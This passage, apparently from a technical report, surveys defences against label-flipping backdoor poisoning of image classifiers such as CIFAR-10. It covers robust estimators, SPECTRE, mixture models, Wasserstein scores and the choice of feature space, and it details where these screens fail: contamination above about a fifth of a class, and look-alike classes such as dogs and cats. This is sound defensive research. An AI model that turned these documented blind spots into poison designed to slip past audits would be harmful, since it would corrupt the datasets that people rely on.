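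Trimming works only if the provisional average is still closer to the honest images than to the flips. The auditor must also guess how much to discard. Dey and Islam trimmed 20% of each class before computing its average and did not test other values. In the dog-to-cat attack, 23% of the images labeled cat were dogs, so even a trim that removed only dogs would have left about 200 of them among the 5,200 remaining images. Trimming still improved the ranking, raising AUPRC from 0.673 to 0.727. In the truck-to-deer attack, where the untrimmed averages already worked well, AUPRC rose only from 0.968 to 0.976.

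Trimming a clean class causes swamping. In a Gaussian class with no flips, discarding the farthest 20% along one feature reduces the variance to 0.44 times its original value. A cut-off meant to flag 1% of honest images would then flag about 9%. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the trimmed variance by a constant, but the constant comes from the Gaussian model and is only as accurate as that model. Dey and Islam avoided the problem because their score uses class averages and no covariance.

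### The minimum covariance determinant

Simple trimming starts from an average that the flipped labels have already moved. The minimum covariance determinant (MCD), a robust estimator that the statistician Peter Rousseeuw introduced in the 1980s, avoids this by computing the average and covariance from a compact subset of the class. The auditor chooses the subset size h, which must be at least half the class. The MCD then uses the h images whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, and so the smallest volume.

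Checking every subset is impossible for a class of thousands, so auditors use an approximation called Fast-MCD. It starts from a small random subset, computes the subset's average and covariance, and uses them to measure the Mahalanobis distance of every image in the class. It then keeps the h closest images, recomputes the average and covariance from them, and repeats. No step can increase the determinant of the covariance, so the procedure converges. Because it may converge on a poor subset, the algorithm tries many random starts and keeps the result with the smallest determinant.

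The usual measure of an estimator's robustness is its breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that can push the estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. For the ordinary average and covariance it is practically zero, because one sufficiently extreme image can move them any distance. For the MCD it is roughly the share of images left out of the subset. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the subset size with the highest breakdown point as h = (n + q + 1)/2, rounded down, where n is the number of images and q the number of features. For the 6,499 images labelled "cat" and 20 features, h is 3,260 and the breakdown point is just under 50%. Another common choice, 75% of the class, makes better use of clean data but has a breakdown point of about 25%, barely above the share of mislabelled images in the dog-to-cat attack.

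A high breakdown point doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. If the flipped images overlap with the correctly labeled ones, as dogs overlap with cats, the most compact half of the class will contain some of both. A cluster of nearly identical images can also distort the estimate because it takes up almost no volume. In the 20-feature example, suppose the trucks were copies of a single picture that matched the average deer in the other 19 features. A subset with all of these trucks would have a smaller determinant than one with only deer, so the MCD would select it.

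Zhang and colleagues also describe a cellwise MCD, which discards individual feature values instead of whole images. It suits data in which a few measurements are corrupt. An image with a flipped label still has good features, so discarding whole images suits label screening better. Zhang and colleagues designed their own detector for other tasks, such as finding machine-written text, and they reduce the number of features by random projection before estimating a covariance.

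### How SPECTRE works

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) presents a defence for cases where an earlier method, by Tran and colleagues, fails. The earlier method finds the direction in which a class varies most and removes the images farthest along it. This works when the poisoned images cause that variation. In eight of Tran and colleagues' attacks at 10% poisoning, at most seven poisoned images remained. But if the clean images vary more in another direction, the method removes unusual clean images instead. When Hayase and colleagues added 125 truck images with a one-pixel trigger to the deer class, the method removed about 187 images, none of them poisoned. Attack success rose from 63% before the removal to 83% after retraining.

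SPECTRE starts from the features of a network trained on the poisoned data. For the class under test it does the following:

1. It projects the features, 4,096 per image in the CIFAR-10 tests, onto the k directions in which the class varies most.
2. It estimates the average and covariance of the honest images with a robust filter.
3. It rescales all the images so that, according to those estimates, honest images have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. This is called whitening. The squared length of a whitened image is its D².
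4. It scores the whitened images and removes the highest-scoring ones, 1.5 times as many as the number of poisoned images it assumes.

The filter in the second step relies on the class being Gaussian. A cluster of bad images inflates the variance, and an ordinary covariance estimate includes that inflation. But in a Gaussian class the variance also determines how much the squared values should vary, and a small distant cluster makes them vary too much. The filter finds the combination of features where this excess is largest, discards the most extreme images there, and repeats until no excess remains. For Gaussian data with a small enough share ε of bad points, the error in the estimated covariance is at most roughly proportional to ε log(1/ε), regardless of the number of features.

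That guarantee requires a number of images proportional to the square of the number of features, far more than 5,000 when there are 4,096 features. This is why SPECTRE first projects the features onto k dimensions. The projection may lose the direction that separates the poison if k is too small, and the estimate becomes unreliable if k is too large. With k fixed at 100, SPECTRE removed 87% of the poison on average but only 4% in its worst case. Hayase and colleagues choose k automatically by trying many values and keeping the one that makes the full dataset look most anomalous relative to the cleaned data. With k chosen this way, SPECTRE removed 98% on average and 87% at worst.

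SPECTRE's final score gives more weight to the directions in which the class is most stretched after whitening, without ignoring the rest. The remaining poison may stretch the class in one direction or in several. D² weighs all directions equally, which obscures a signal confined to one of them, while using only the most stretched direction misses poison spread over several. In one test with 250 poisoned images, robust D² left 69 in place, the single direction left 97, and SPECTRE's score left 30.

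Hayase and colleagues also tested what the robust estimate contributes. The table shows how many poisoned images each version removed from a class with 5,000 clean images.

| Attack | Poisoned images | No whitening | Ordinary covariance | Robust covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one-pixel trigger | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| one-pixel trigger | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| three pixels, one per image | 125 | 0 | 37 | 123 |
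| two wave patterns, one per image | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |

Masking is severe here even though the contamination rate is only 2.4%, far below the 13% in the one-feature example. Replacing the ordinary covariance with a robust one, with no other change, raised the number of poisoned examples removed from at most 51 of 125 to nearly all of them.

Those tests mostly used trucks labelled "deer", and SPECTRE did worse on other pairs. It removed one of 125 poisoned images when dogs were labelled "cat" and the trigger was split over three pixels, and none of 125 when deer were labelled "automobile". Hayase and colleagues suspect that in such cases the network merges clean and poisoned images before the layer that SPECTRE examines.

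They also tested at most 500 poisoned images for every 5,000 honest ones, a contamination rate of 9%. For two tight groups far apart, the excess variation the filter checks for disappears once the smaller group exceeds about 21% of the class. Beyond that point, the squares vary less than they would under a Gaussian, and the filter accepts the contaminated covariance unchanged. The dog-to-cat attack, at 23%, is just past this limit.

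Dey and Islam ran SPECTRE on FLIP's labels and deleted the most suspicious 20% of every class, which also removed many clean images. Attack success fell from 99.7% to 1.0% for truck to deer, but only from 94.7% to 51.3% for dog to cat. The higher contamination rate may partly explain the weaker result for dog to cat, though the resemblance between dogs and cats probably matters more.

SPECTRE also needs the number of poisoned images as an input, which an auditor doesn't have.

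### Letting a class have several groups

The remedies so far treat the correctly labeled images in a class as one cluster and everything else as contamination. But a class may contain several groups, such as deer in snow and deer in forest, and a robust estimator could discard a small group of correctly labeled images along with the images whose labels were flipped. A mixture model describes a class as a combination of several Gaussians, each with its own average and covariance. The images with flipped labels can then have their own Gaussian, so they no longer distort the estimates for the correctly labeled images.

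This removes the masking, but a flipped truck is then close to the average of a group of flipped trucks, so its distance to that group is small. To recognize it, the auditor has to check whether the group fits another class better.

Li, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *A BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers*, turn this question into a trade-off between fit and simplicity. They use the Bayesian information criterion, for which lower values are better:

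BIC = ½ m ln T − L

Here m is the total number of parameters in the models, T is the number of training images, and L is the log-likelihood, which measures how well the models fit the data. The method first fits a mixture to each class, choosing the number of groups that gives the lowest BIC. Then it considers three options for every group: keep it, remove it and reassign its images to the best-fitting groups in any class, or keep it but move out the images that another class fits better. It makes the one change that lowers BIC most, refits the affected groups, and repeats until no change helps. Finally it deletes every image that has ended up outside its labeled class.

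On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used 512 features and ignored correlations within each group, so each group has 1,024 parameters. With 24,000 training images, removing a group improves the first term by about 5,160. If the group contains 200 truck images with flipped labels, removing it improves the overall objective if reassigning them lowers the log-likelihood by less than about 26 per image. Trucks that fit the truck class almost as well as their own small group will easily meet that condition.

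Li and colleagues' heaviest CIFAR-10 attack added 800 mislabelled images to each of five 4,000-image classes, 200 from each of the other four, for a contamination rate of 17%. The method found about 93% of the wrong labels, roughly 3,700, and cleaning raised the retrained classifier's accuracy from 74.3% to 84.2%. But the method also flagged 16% of the correctly labelled images, about 3,250. On STL10, a smaller set of larger pictures, the false-positive rate stayed below 0.3%, so the paper's statement that the method falsely reports almost no clean samples is true of STL10 but not of CIFAR-10.

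The method doesn't need to know the number of flips or which classes contain them, which is an advantage over SPECTRE. It is less useful for deciding whether an attack happened, because it counts a dataset as poisoned if any image moves to another class, and it moved 2.7% of the images in unpoisoned CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues found that such images tend to fit two classes about equally well. They exclude backdoors from the method's scope, so we can infer little from these results about how it would handle FLIP.

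### When the flips are the majority

Suppose a class labelled "deer" is 40% deer and 60% trucks. An attacker might have added trucks to a class of deer, or "deer" might be this dataset's name for trucks and the attacker might have added the animals. The features are the same in both cases, so any estimator that uses only the features must give the same answer in both and be wrong in one. No such estimator can therefore have a breakdown point above one half. If more than half of the deer class is poisoned, a robust method working as designed fits the trucks and flags the deer as outliers.

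In CIFAR-10, mislabelled images from one source class can't form a majority of another class, because relabelling all 5,000 trucks as deer would only match the number of correctly labelled deer. Rare classes are much more exposed. In a dataset of 50,000 images, 401 flips are less than 1% of the labels but enough to outnumber the correctly labelled images in a class of 400. The attacker needs fewer flips into that class if other flips move correctly labelled images out of it.

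Comparing classes can help show which group within a class is mislabeled. If most trucks are still labeled "truck", the comparison can show that the larger group in "deer" belongs elsewhere. It can also go wrong if it starts from the wrong class, as Li and colleagues found with email. They put 6,000 legitimate messages into the spam class, where they made up 40% of the total. An earlier version of their method always cleaned the legitimate class first, comparing it with the contaminated spam class. It deleted 39% of the correctly labeled emails and only 11% of the planted ones. The newer version, which can start with any group in either class, deleted 6.5% of the correctly labeled emails and 89% of the planted ones. An auditor with a reference sample of checked images would not have to infer from the suspect data which group is correctly labeled.

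## Wasserstein distance between sets of images

Wasserstein distance compares two sets of images, such as the images labelled "deer" in a suspect archive and a reference sample of deer, whereas Mahalanobis distance scores one image at a time. It is also called earth mover's distance because one set can be pictured as a pile of earth being reshaped into the other.

### The cheapest transport plan

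A transport plan lists how much weight moves from each point of one set to each point of the other. The order-t Wasserstein distance between distributions U and V is

W_t(U, V) = ( min over π of ∫ ‖u − v‖ᵗ dπ(u, v) )^(1/t)

where π ranges over all plans that turn U into V, and ‖u − v‖ is the distance between two points in feature space. The order t is usually 1 or 2. At order 1, a move costs its weight times its length. Order 2 squares the lengths, so one long move costs more than several short ones with the same total length.

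If both sets contain N equally weighted images, at least one optimal plan pairs each image in one set with one image in the other. There are N! possible pairings, but with a single feature there is no need to search through them, because sorting both sets and pairing the images in order, starting with the smallest, always gives an optimal plan. The table applies this rule to two suspect sets, with {1, 2, 3, 4} as the reference.

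| Suspect set | Gaps after sorting | First-order distance | Second-order distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3, 8} | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 4/4 = 1 | √(16/4) = 2 |
| {2, 3, 4, 5} | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4/4 = 1 | √(4/4) = 1 |

The first-order distance is the same for one gross outlier as for a small shift of every image. An auditor with only that figure couldn't tell a truck image among deer images from a new scanner that made every image slightly brighter. The second-order distance is twice as large for the outlier, so computing both gives a rough idea of whether the discrepancy comes from a few images or from all of them.

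Gaussian distributions have a closed form at order 2:

W₂² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½)

The subscripts mark the two distributions, tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries, and the power ½ is a matrix square root. With one feature, this reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation. In the earlier example with 23% trucks, the class average moved from 0 to 1.15 and the standard deviation rose from 1 to 2.28, so the formula gives √(1.15² + 1.28²), or about 1.7. The actual distance is about 1.8. The two differ because the class with trucks has two humps and is no longer Gaussian. The formula never overstates the distance, and it doesn't require matching individual images.

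### Why the comparison needs the labels

Label flips do not change the images, so the Wasserstein distance between the training images before and after the attack is exactly zero, however many labels the attacker flipped. A screen that compares a whole archive with a reference sample and ignores the labels will therefore return the same result with or without the poison.

Label flips change which images each class contains, so an auditor can compare the images labelled "deer" with reference images of deer, and do the same for every other class. If an attacker relabels randomly chosen trucks as deer, nearly all the evidence is in the deer class, because the remaining trucks still look like a normal sample of trucks.

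The auditor can also compare images and labels jointly, but then the plan needs a price for changing a label, and the words "truck" and "deer" have no natural distance between them. Just, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *LAVA*, a method for valuing training data, take that price from the images. Moving a training image x with label y onto a reference image x′ with label y′ costs

C = d(x, x′) + c · W(training images labelled y, reference images labelled y′)

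where d is ordinary distance in feature space and c sets the weight of the label term. A truck labelled "deer" is expensive to move anywhere. A reference truck is close in appearance but far away in label, and a reference deer is the reverse. A correctly labelled truck can go to a reference truck cheaply on both counts.

The distance needs both its image term and its label term. When Just and colleagues multiplied the image term by 100, their method found wrong labels no better than random selection, as expected if it was effectively comparing two unlabelled sets of images. Multiplying the label term also made detection worse. That term is the same for every image with a given label, so it can't separate a truck mislabelled as a deer from the real deer.

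Concentrated flips weaken the label term, because the training classes it compares include the mislabelled images. Suppose deer and trucks have the same spread and lie δ apart, and trucks make up a share ε of the images labelled "deer". The order-1 Wasserstein distance from that class is εδ to the reference deer and (1 − ε)δ to the reference trucks. Sending one of its images to a reference truck instead of a reference deer therefore adds only (1 − 2ε)δ to the label cost, which is 0.54δ at a contamination rate of 23% and zero at 50%.

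### How much contamination shows up

These figures follow from a general rule. If a share ε of a class moves by δ in one direction, the first-order Wasserstein distance between the old class and the new one is exactly εδ. The distance is at most εδ because a transport plan that moves only those images moves the class by εδ on average. It is also at least εδ because the class mean shifts by εδ, and no plan can shift the mean farther than it moves the images on average. Farokhi (2020) proves a more general upper bound in *Regularization Helps with Mitigating Poisoning Attacks*. If a share β of the data is malicious, the mixture is at most β times as far from the clean distribution as the malicious data are.

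Two clean samples also differ from each other, so εδ is only informative when compared with that difference. For one Gaussian feature with variance 1, two clean samples of 5,000 images are about 0.026 apart on average. If trucks lie 5 units from deer, a contamination rate of 3% produces a distance of 0.15, roughly six times the distance between clean samples, and a rate of 23% produces 1.15. Ten trucks among 5,000 images produce only 0.01, which is too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

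Unlike the masked Mahalanobis scores, this distance rises as the cluster of flips grows, because the flips don't distort the reference sample.

Clean samples are much farther apart when there are many features. With d features (d > 2), the distance between samples of n images shrinks only at a rate of about n^(−1/d), so halving it with 20 features takes about a million times as many images. In a 20-feature Gaussian class with variance 1 in each direction, a typical deer's nearest neighbour in another sample of 5,000 is more than 3 units away, so the first-order distance between two clean samples also exceeds 3. If mislabelled trucks differ from deer by 5 in one feature, deer in their place would already have to be moved most of that distance. At 23% contamination, the trucks therefore add less than the 1.15 that the rule gives for whole distributions. An auditor can still detect the increase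 if clean samples all give nearly the same distance, and can check this by repeatedly drawing pairs of clean samples matched in size to the real comparison.

Computing the Wasserstein distance exactly is also slow, because the time grows at least with the cube of the number of images. Most software therefore uses entropic regularization, which makes the problem easier by adding a penalty for concentrated transport plans. The usual algorithm for this, Sinkhorn's, still needs the distance between every image in one set and every image in the other. *SAVA* (Kessler, Le and Nguyen, 2024) puts the memory for a table of these distances at 74 GB for 100,000 images in each set and 7,450 GB for a million.

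The sliced Wasserstein distance reduces both problems. The program picks a random direction in feature space and projects every image onto it, giving one list of numbers for each set of images. It sorts the two lists, computes the one-dimensional distance between them, and repeats this for many directions. The result is the average of these distances or, for order t, the t-th root of the average of their t-th powers.

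Since every comparison is one-dimensional, the distance between clean samples shrinks with sample size as quickly as it does with one feature. The signal is also weaker, because most random directions are nearly perpendicular to the one that separates trucks from deer. With 20 features, a random direction preserves on average 18% of a displacement. Contamination of 3% then gives a first-order sliced distance of 0.15 × 0.18 = 0.027, about the same as the distance between two clean samples. Contamination of 23% gives 0.21, eight times the distance between clean samples. The sliced screen would therefore find the concentrated attack in this example and probably miss the lighter one.

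### From a suspicious set to suspicious images

So far, the distance only shows that a set of images is abnormal. To decide which labels to inspect, the auditor needs a score for each image.

One candidate score for an image is its transport cost, which is how far the optimal plan moves it. Between {1, 2, 3, 8} and {1, 2, 3, 4}, the 8 accounts for the whole cost. For {2, 3, 4, 5}, the scores depend on which plan the software returns. Moving every point down by 1 covers a total distance of 4, but so does moving the 5 to 1 and leaving the others alone. Both plans are optimal at order 1, but the first divides the cost equally among the images and the second assigns it all to one. At order 2, only the first plan is optimal.

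Another way to score an image is to remove it, give the remaining images equal weight, and recompute the distance to the reference. Removing the 8 from {1, 2, 3, 8} halves the first-order distance from 1 to 0.5, while removing any other point raises it to at least 1.67. But removing the 5 from {2, 3, 4, 5} also halves the distance, even though the 5 has shifted no farther than the other points. If a new scanner has shifted a whole class, this score will flag the images that lie farthest in the direction of the shift.

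*Sliced-Wasserstein Distance-based Data Selection* (Pallage and Lesage-Landry, 2025) describes an outlier filter that needs no reference sample. For each candidate point, the filter computes the sliced-Wasserstein distance between the dataset without that point and the dataset without another randomly chosen point. Each distance above a threshold counts as a vote against the candidate, and the filter marks candidates with enough votes as outliers.

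Pallage and Lesage-Landry's analysis shows that transport adds little here. Each reduced dataset has one point that the other lacks, and at order 1 the optimal plan only moves one of those points onto the other. The full Wasserstein distance is then exactly ‖z_k − z_l‖/(N − 1), where z_k and z_l are the removed points and N is the size of the dataset. For this distance, the vote only measures what share of the other points lie far from the candidate. They use this result to build a much faster version that computes ordinary distances without solving a transport problem.

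They tested the filter on tables of numbers, not on images or flipped labels. Errors were scaled so that the best method on each dataset scored 0 and the worst scored 1. On six regression datasets with added noise, the fast version led to an average error of 0.38, compared with 0.51 without filtering and 0.53 with a sliced version that works on parts of the data. The filter is good at finding points far from all the others but can miss points that are unusual only compared with nearby points. In a two-dimensional illustration, lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 removed a whole minority group along with the outliers. As with the robust estimators, such a group could just as well be correctly labelled.

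LAVA measures how sensitive the distance is to each image's weight. It gets this from the dual of the transport problem, an equivalent problem that assigns a number f_i to each training image and g_j to each reference image. The solver makes the average f plus the average g as large as possible, subject to f_i + g_j never exceeding the cost C of moving image i onto image j. The maximum equals the cost of the cheapest plan. An image's score is

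f_i − (average of f over all the other training images)

A high positive score means giving the image more weight, while giving the others less, would move the training set further from the reference. The solver produces all the scores in a single run, whereas removing 50,000 images one at a time would require 50,000 runs. Just and colleagues scored 100,000 images from ImageNet-100 in just under two hours, less than half the time of the fastest competing method they timed.

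Strictly, the scores' predictions apply only to small changes in an image's weight. In CIFAR-10 tests, they were exact for changes of up to about 5% to 25% of that weight, whereas removing an image is a change of 100%. Just and colleagues found the error acceptable for the two images they examined in detail. In *KAIROS*, Zhu, Prashant and colleagues (2025) argue that Wasserstein-based scores misrank images by the true effect of leaving each one out. They propose a score based on the maximum mean discrepancy, another distance between distributions, and report better results with it on mislabelled and poisoned data.

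The regularized solver adds another approximation. Just and colleagues claimed that it can still recover the exact ranking, but Kessler and colleagues found that the proof omits the constraint that a plan can't move negative weight and uses the wrong formula for the penalty. Their corrected formula includes a term from the unregularized problem, so the regularized solution alone can't recover the exact ranking. In practice, both methods rank images by the approximate scores.

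### LAVA and SAVA on wrong labels

Just and colleagues trained a small network on 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, which also served as the reference, and used it to compute features for the 50,000 training images. They then gave 25% of the training images random labels. LAVA found more of the wrong labels than the other methods they tested, including nearest-neighbour and influence-based scores. The features didn't have to be very good for this, since the network classified only about 65% of the training images correctly.

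The only precise figure for this test comes from a smaller reference sample of 2,000 images, with which LAVA reached a detection rate of 80% after removing 25,000 training images. The paper defines detection rate as the share of removed images that are bad, but that would mean 20,000 bad images, and there were at most 12,500 wrong labels. The figure only makes sense as recall. On that reading, precision was about 40%, compared with 25% for removing images at random, so most of the removed images were correctly labeled.

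Another experiment by Just and colleagues is closer to a targeted flip. They took one class and divided its images equally among the other nine, so that about 10% of the images in each were mislabeled. When deer were labeled as trucks, they made up 94% of the 500 most suspicious images, compared with 46% when cats were labeled as dogs. SPECTRE also had more trouble with cats and dogs than with trucks and deer. Transport has this trouble because δ is small between similar classes, which makes both the image term and the label term small.

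None of these tests used label flips that an attacker had chosen to plant a backdoor. The closest test used a conventional backdoor attack, in which 2,500 images carried a visible square and the label "airplane", making up about a third of that class. At least 80% of these images were among the 10,000 that LAVA ranked as most suspicious. The square helped the screen by making the images themselves unusual, but a label-only backdoor leaves the images unchanged.

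SAVA adapts the method to larger datasets. It splits the training and reference sets into batches, of 1,024 images by default, and solves a small transport problem for each pair of batches. It then solves another transport problem that treats each batch as a point, and uses the resulting plan to weight each image's scores from the small problems. SAVA only needs to keep the image distances for one pair of batches in memory at a time.

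Kessler and colleagues changed 30% of the CIFAR-10 training labels at random and inspected the 12,500 most suspicious images. LAVA ran out of memory on the full dataset with a 12 GB graphics card, but SAVA did not. They state that SAVA detected all the corruptions, but 15,000 labels were wrong, so inspecting 12,500 images could reveal at most 83% of them. A nearest-neighbour score and Data-OOB, a method based on many small models, did as well as SAVA, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer optimal transport to simpler methods for random label flips. SAVA did better than both when the attacker had altered the images.

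SAVA was also tested on natural label errors in Clothing1M, a set of over a million clothing pictures from the web. A classifier trained on all the noisy data was 67.6% accurate. After SAVA removed the most suspicious images, accuracy rose to 70.0%, the best result among the methods compared. The features came from a network trained on 47,570 additional images with clean labels, which an auditor might not have. It is also impossible to tell from the gain in accuracy how many of the removed labels were wrong.

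A transport score can rank data backwards. *CAVA* (2026) tested a LAVA-type score on complementary labels, which name a class that an image does not belong to. In some settings the score ranked the wrong labels as the most valuable data, with an AUROC as low as 0.04. This reversal may not occur with ordinary labels, but an auditor could check for it by deliberately flipping a few labels and seeing where they rank before relying on the score.

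### Training a model to withstand the poison

Wasserstein distance is also used in defences that don't involve detecting bad labels. Farokhi trains a model to perform well on every distribution within a chosen Wasserstein radius ρ of the training data. If ρ is large enough to include the clean distribution, the model's worst-case loss is an upper bound on its loss on clean data.

Checking every distribution in the radius is hard, so Farokhi minimizes an upper bound on the worst case:

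average training loss + ρ · L(θ)

where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and L(θ) is the most that the loss can change per unit of distance when an example moves. The second term penalizes models that react sharply to small changes. For the regression models in the paper it amounts to a penalty on large coefficients, a standard technique that many practitioners already use for other reasons.

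This training produces no suspicion scores and removes no images, so an agency that used it would not learn whether anyone had tampered with its labels. The guarantee also requires a radius large enough to cover the sampling error plus β times the distance between the malicious and clean data. The sampling error shrinks very slowly when there are many features, and a defender usually knows neither β nor the distance. A radius chosen to be safe can make the penalty so strong that the model fits poorly.

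Label flips are also difficult to handle because the formulation represents classes as integers and measures distance over inputs and labels together. In CIFAR-10's standard numbering, relabelling a truck (9) as a deer (4) moves the label by 5, while relabelling a dog (5) as a cat (3) moves it by 2. Those distances reflect only the order of the class list. Farokhi demonstrated the method on tables of wine ratings, house prices and incomes. A version for image labels would need a more meaningful label distance, such as the one LAVA computes from the images in each class.

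## The feature space in which distances are measured

Mahalanobis and Wasserstein screens both work on lists of numbers, and the auditor chooses which numbers represent each image. The main options are raw pixel values, compressed pixel values, features from a network trained on the suspect labels, and features from a frozen encoder. If trucks and deer occupy the same region of the chosen space, no formula can find a mislabelled truck there.

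### Raw and compressed pixels

A CIFAR-10 picture has three colour values for each of its 1,024 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. Computing distances from these numbers doesn't require a neural network, and a wrong label doesn't change the numbers. But pixel distances mostly reflect differences in brightness, colour and position. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, adding 0.1 to every value moves a picture by 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, while turning one black pixel white moves it by √3, or about 1.7. A brown truck on grass can therefore be closer to a brown deer on grass than to a white truck on a road.

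Tran and colleagues encountered this problem in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. Their method scores each image by ((x − μ) · v)², where v is the direction in which its class varies most, so it works only if the poisoned images cause that variation. At 10% contamination, a tight cluster at distance δ from the clean images adds 0.09δ² to the variance in its direction, so δ may have to be as much as 3.3 times the class's largest natural standard deviation for the method to work.

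The method worked on the later layers of a network trained on the poisoned data but failed on raw pixels. The poisoned images in those tests showed the wrong kind of object for their label and carried a visible mark, but in raw pixels neither difference stood out from the ordinary variation between images.

Pixels also make it hard to estimate the inverse covariance matrix used in Mahalanobis distance. With 3,072 values per image, the covariance matrix has about 4.7 million free entries. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, more than the number of images in most classes, so a covariance matrix estimated from one such class would have no inverse.

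Compression reduces the number of dimensions, but it may discard the information that separates the classes. Suppose that within each class, pictures vary in brightness with a variance of 100 and in shape with a variance of 1, and that trucks differ from deer by 1 in brightness and by 4 in shape. PCA with one direction keeps brightness because it varies more, which leaves the two classes a tenth of a standard deviation apart, whereas keeping shape would have left them four standard deviations apart.

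Kamoi and Kobayashi could keep only nine directions of a trained network's features without losing accuracy, presumably because training had already made the classes differ along those nine. Raw pixels are a weaker choice because no training has separated the classes in them. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress pictures and then rebuild them, has the same weakness because it keeps whatever helps to rebuild the picture, whether or not that helps to tell the classes apart.

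### How training moves a flipped image

A network trained to tell the classes apart learns to ignore most irrelevant variation. If it trains on the suspect labels, however, it also learns to fit the wrong ones. Its last layer computes a score w_c · z for each class c, where z is the image's list of features and w_c is a list of weights for that class, and converts the scores into probabilities p_c. Training lowers the loss −ln p_y, where y is the label the image carries. The change in z that lowers this loss fastest has the direction

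w_y − Σ_c p_c w_c

While the network still classifies a truck labelled "deer" as a truck, p_truck is close to 1 and this direction is roughly w_deer − w_truck. Training therefore adjusts the earlier layers to push the truck's features away from those of other trucks and towards those of deer.

Suppose the truck starts 5 units from the average of a deer class with variance 1, so its D² is 25. If training moves it to 1 unit away, its D² falls to 1, and by this measure it looks like an ordinary deer. According to Dey and Islam, Jha and colleagues analyzed FLIP and saw images with flipped labels move into the target class in this way during training.

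A reference sample wouldn't help much here. If the auditor passes trusted pictures of deer through the same network, they land in the deer region, where the flipped trucks are. The Wasserstein distance between the trusted pictures and the training images labeled deer would then be small, even though the training images include many mislabeled trucks.

How much of the distance remains seems to depend on how long the network trains. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, trained networks on three medical datasets with planted label errors. They scored each image by the uncertainty of the network's prediction, making the score positive if the prediction matched the label and negative if it didn't. They measured success by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

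The score taken halfway through 150 passes over the data beat the score taken at the end in all 15 combinations of dataset and error rate. Summing the scores from every pass did better still. These scores use predictions rather than distances between features, but the results fit the idea that wrong labels become harder to detect as the network learns them.

Training time may also explain why ALED, the Gaussian detector for medical images, does well on these risky features. Chaudhry and colleagues started from pretrained weights, trained for at most 16 passes, and kept the version that did best on a validation set. They argue that wrong labels mostly distort the last layers of a network, so the features just before the final layer still separate the true classes. Their flips were also random, which gave the network no consistent pattern to learn. FLIP chooses its flips to teach a pattern,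 and a network trained on them for a long time is a harder case.

### Changing only the features

Dey and Islam tested that harder case by changing only the features. They used CIFAR-10 with 1,500 labels flipped by FLIP and computed features for the 50,000 training images in four ways. Two sets came from ResNet-32, the small classifier that the attack targets. They trained one copy on the poisoned labels and another on the correct labels, for 200 passes each, and took the 64 features before the output. The other two sets came from frozen DINOv2 encoders, a small one with 384 features and a larger one with 768. They ran the same four detectors on each set, with the same labels and metrics.

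Two of the detectors look at an image's nearest neighbours. Neighbour disagreement is

d(i) = (number of image i's k nearest neighbours that carry a different label) / k

with k set to 20. An image labelled "cat" with 17 neighbours labelled "dog" and three labelled "cat" scores 17/20, or 0.85. The neighbour margin is a finer version. It takes the average similarity to the neighbours with the best competing label and subtracts the average similarity to the neighbours with the assigned label. The remaining two detectors are the comparison with class averages described earlier, with and without trimming.

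Neighbour checks have worked well against other kinds of poisoning. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a defence that removes each training image whose label is not the most common one among its neighbours. Against an attack that altered images but left their labels correct, this caught 799 of 800 poisoned images and discarded 0.6% of the clean ones. Removing the images farthest from their class averages caught only 395 of the poisoned images. But the network that supplied the features was trained only on clean data, so the test did not cover networks that have already fitted the poisoned images.

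In Dey and Islam's dog-to-cat attack, neighbour disagreement had an AUROC of 0.546 on the poisoned classifier's features, barely better than guessing. Its AUROC was 0.967 on features from the small DINOv2 encoder and 0.995 on features from the classifier trained with correct labels. The comparison with class averages did no better on the poisoned features, at 0.511. The table gives the AUPRC, for which random guessing would score about 0.03, with truck to deer before the slash and dog to cat after it.

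| Detector | ResNet-32, poisoned labels | DINOv2, small | DINOv2, larger | ResNet-32, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neighbour disagreement | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.61 / 0.35 | 0.74 / 0.52 | 0.97 / 0.86 |
| neighbour margin | 0.25 / 0.05 | 0.63 / 0.42 | 0.75 / 0.59 | 0.97 / 0.88 |
| class averages | 0.22 / 0.04 | 0.97 / 0.67 | 0.99 / 0.85 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| trimmed class averages | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.98 / 0.73 | 0.99 / 0.87 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

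The drop from 0.995 to 0.546 between the two ResNet-32 classifiers must come from fitting the poisoned labels, because the classifiers differ only in their labels. They have the same design, training recipe and number of features, and they trained on the same images. The last column is needed because a comparison with DINOv2 alone could not isolate the effect of the labels. DINOv2 is a much larger network than ResNet-32, produces more features, and learned from far more pictures without using labels, and any of these differences could have made its features better for finding wrong labels.

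The control's network was trained on the correct labels of the same images it later helped to score, so its results do not show how well a classifier's features could work in a real audit. Dey and Islam present the control as an upper bound, not as a defence, because an auditor who already had the correct label for every image would not need an audit.

The table only partly supports their conclusion that the feature space, rather than the statistic, decides the result. No statistic made the screen work on the poisoned features, but once the features were good, the statistic mattered about as much as the space. In the dog-to-cat attack, moving neighbour disagreement from the poisoned features to the small encoder raised its AUPRC from 0.05 to 0.35. Switching to trimmed class averages on the same encoder raised AUPRC to 0.73. Neighbour disagreement scored lower partly because a count of 20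 neighbours can take only 21 values. In the truck-to-deer attack, 396 images tied for the highest score, so the detector couldn't rank them against each other.

Similar classes also remain a problem for a frozen encoder. With correct labels, 265 of the 5,000 dogs had at least half of their DINOv2 neighbours in the cat class, so relabelling them "cat" would not have made them stand out from their neighbours. No truck had half or more of its neighbours in the deer class.

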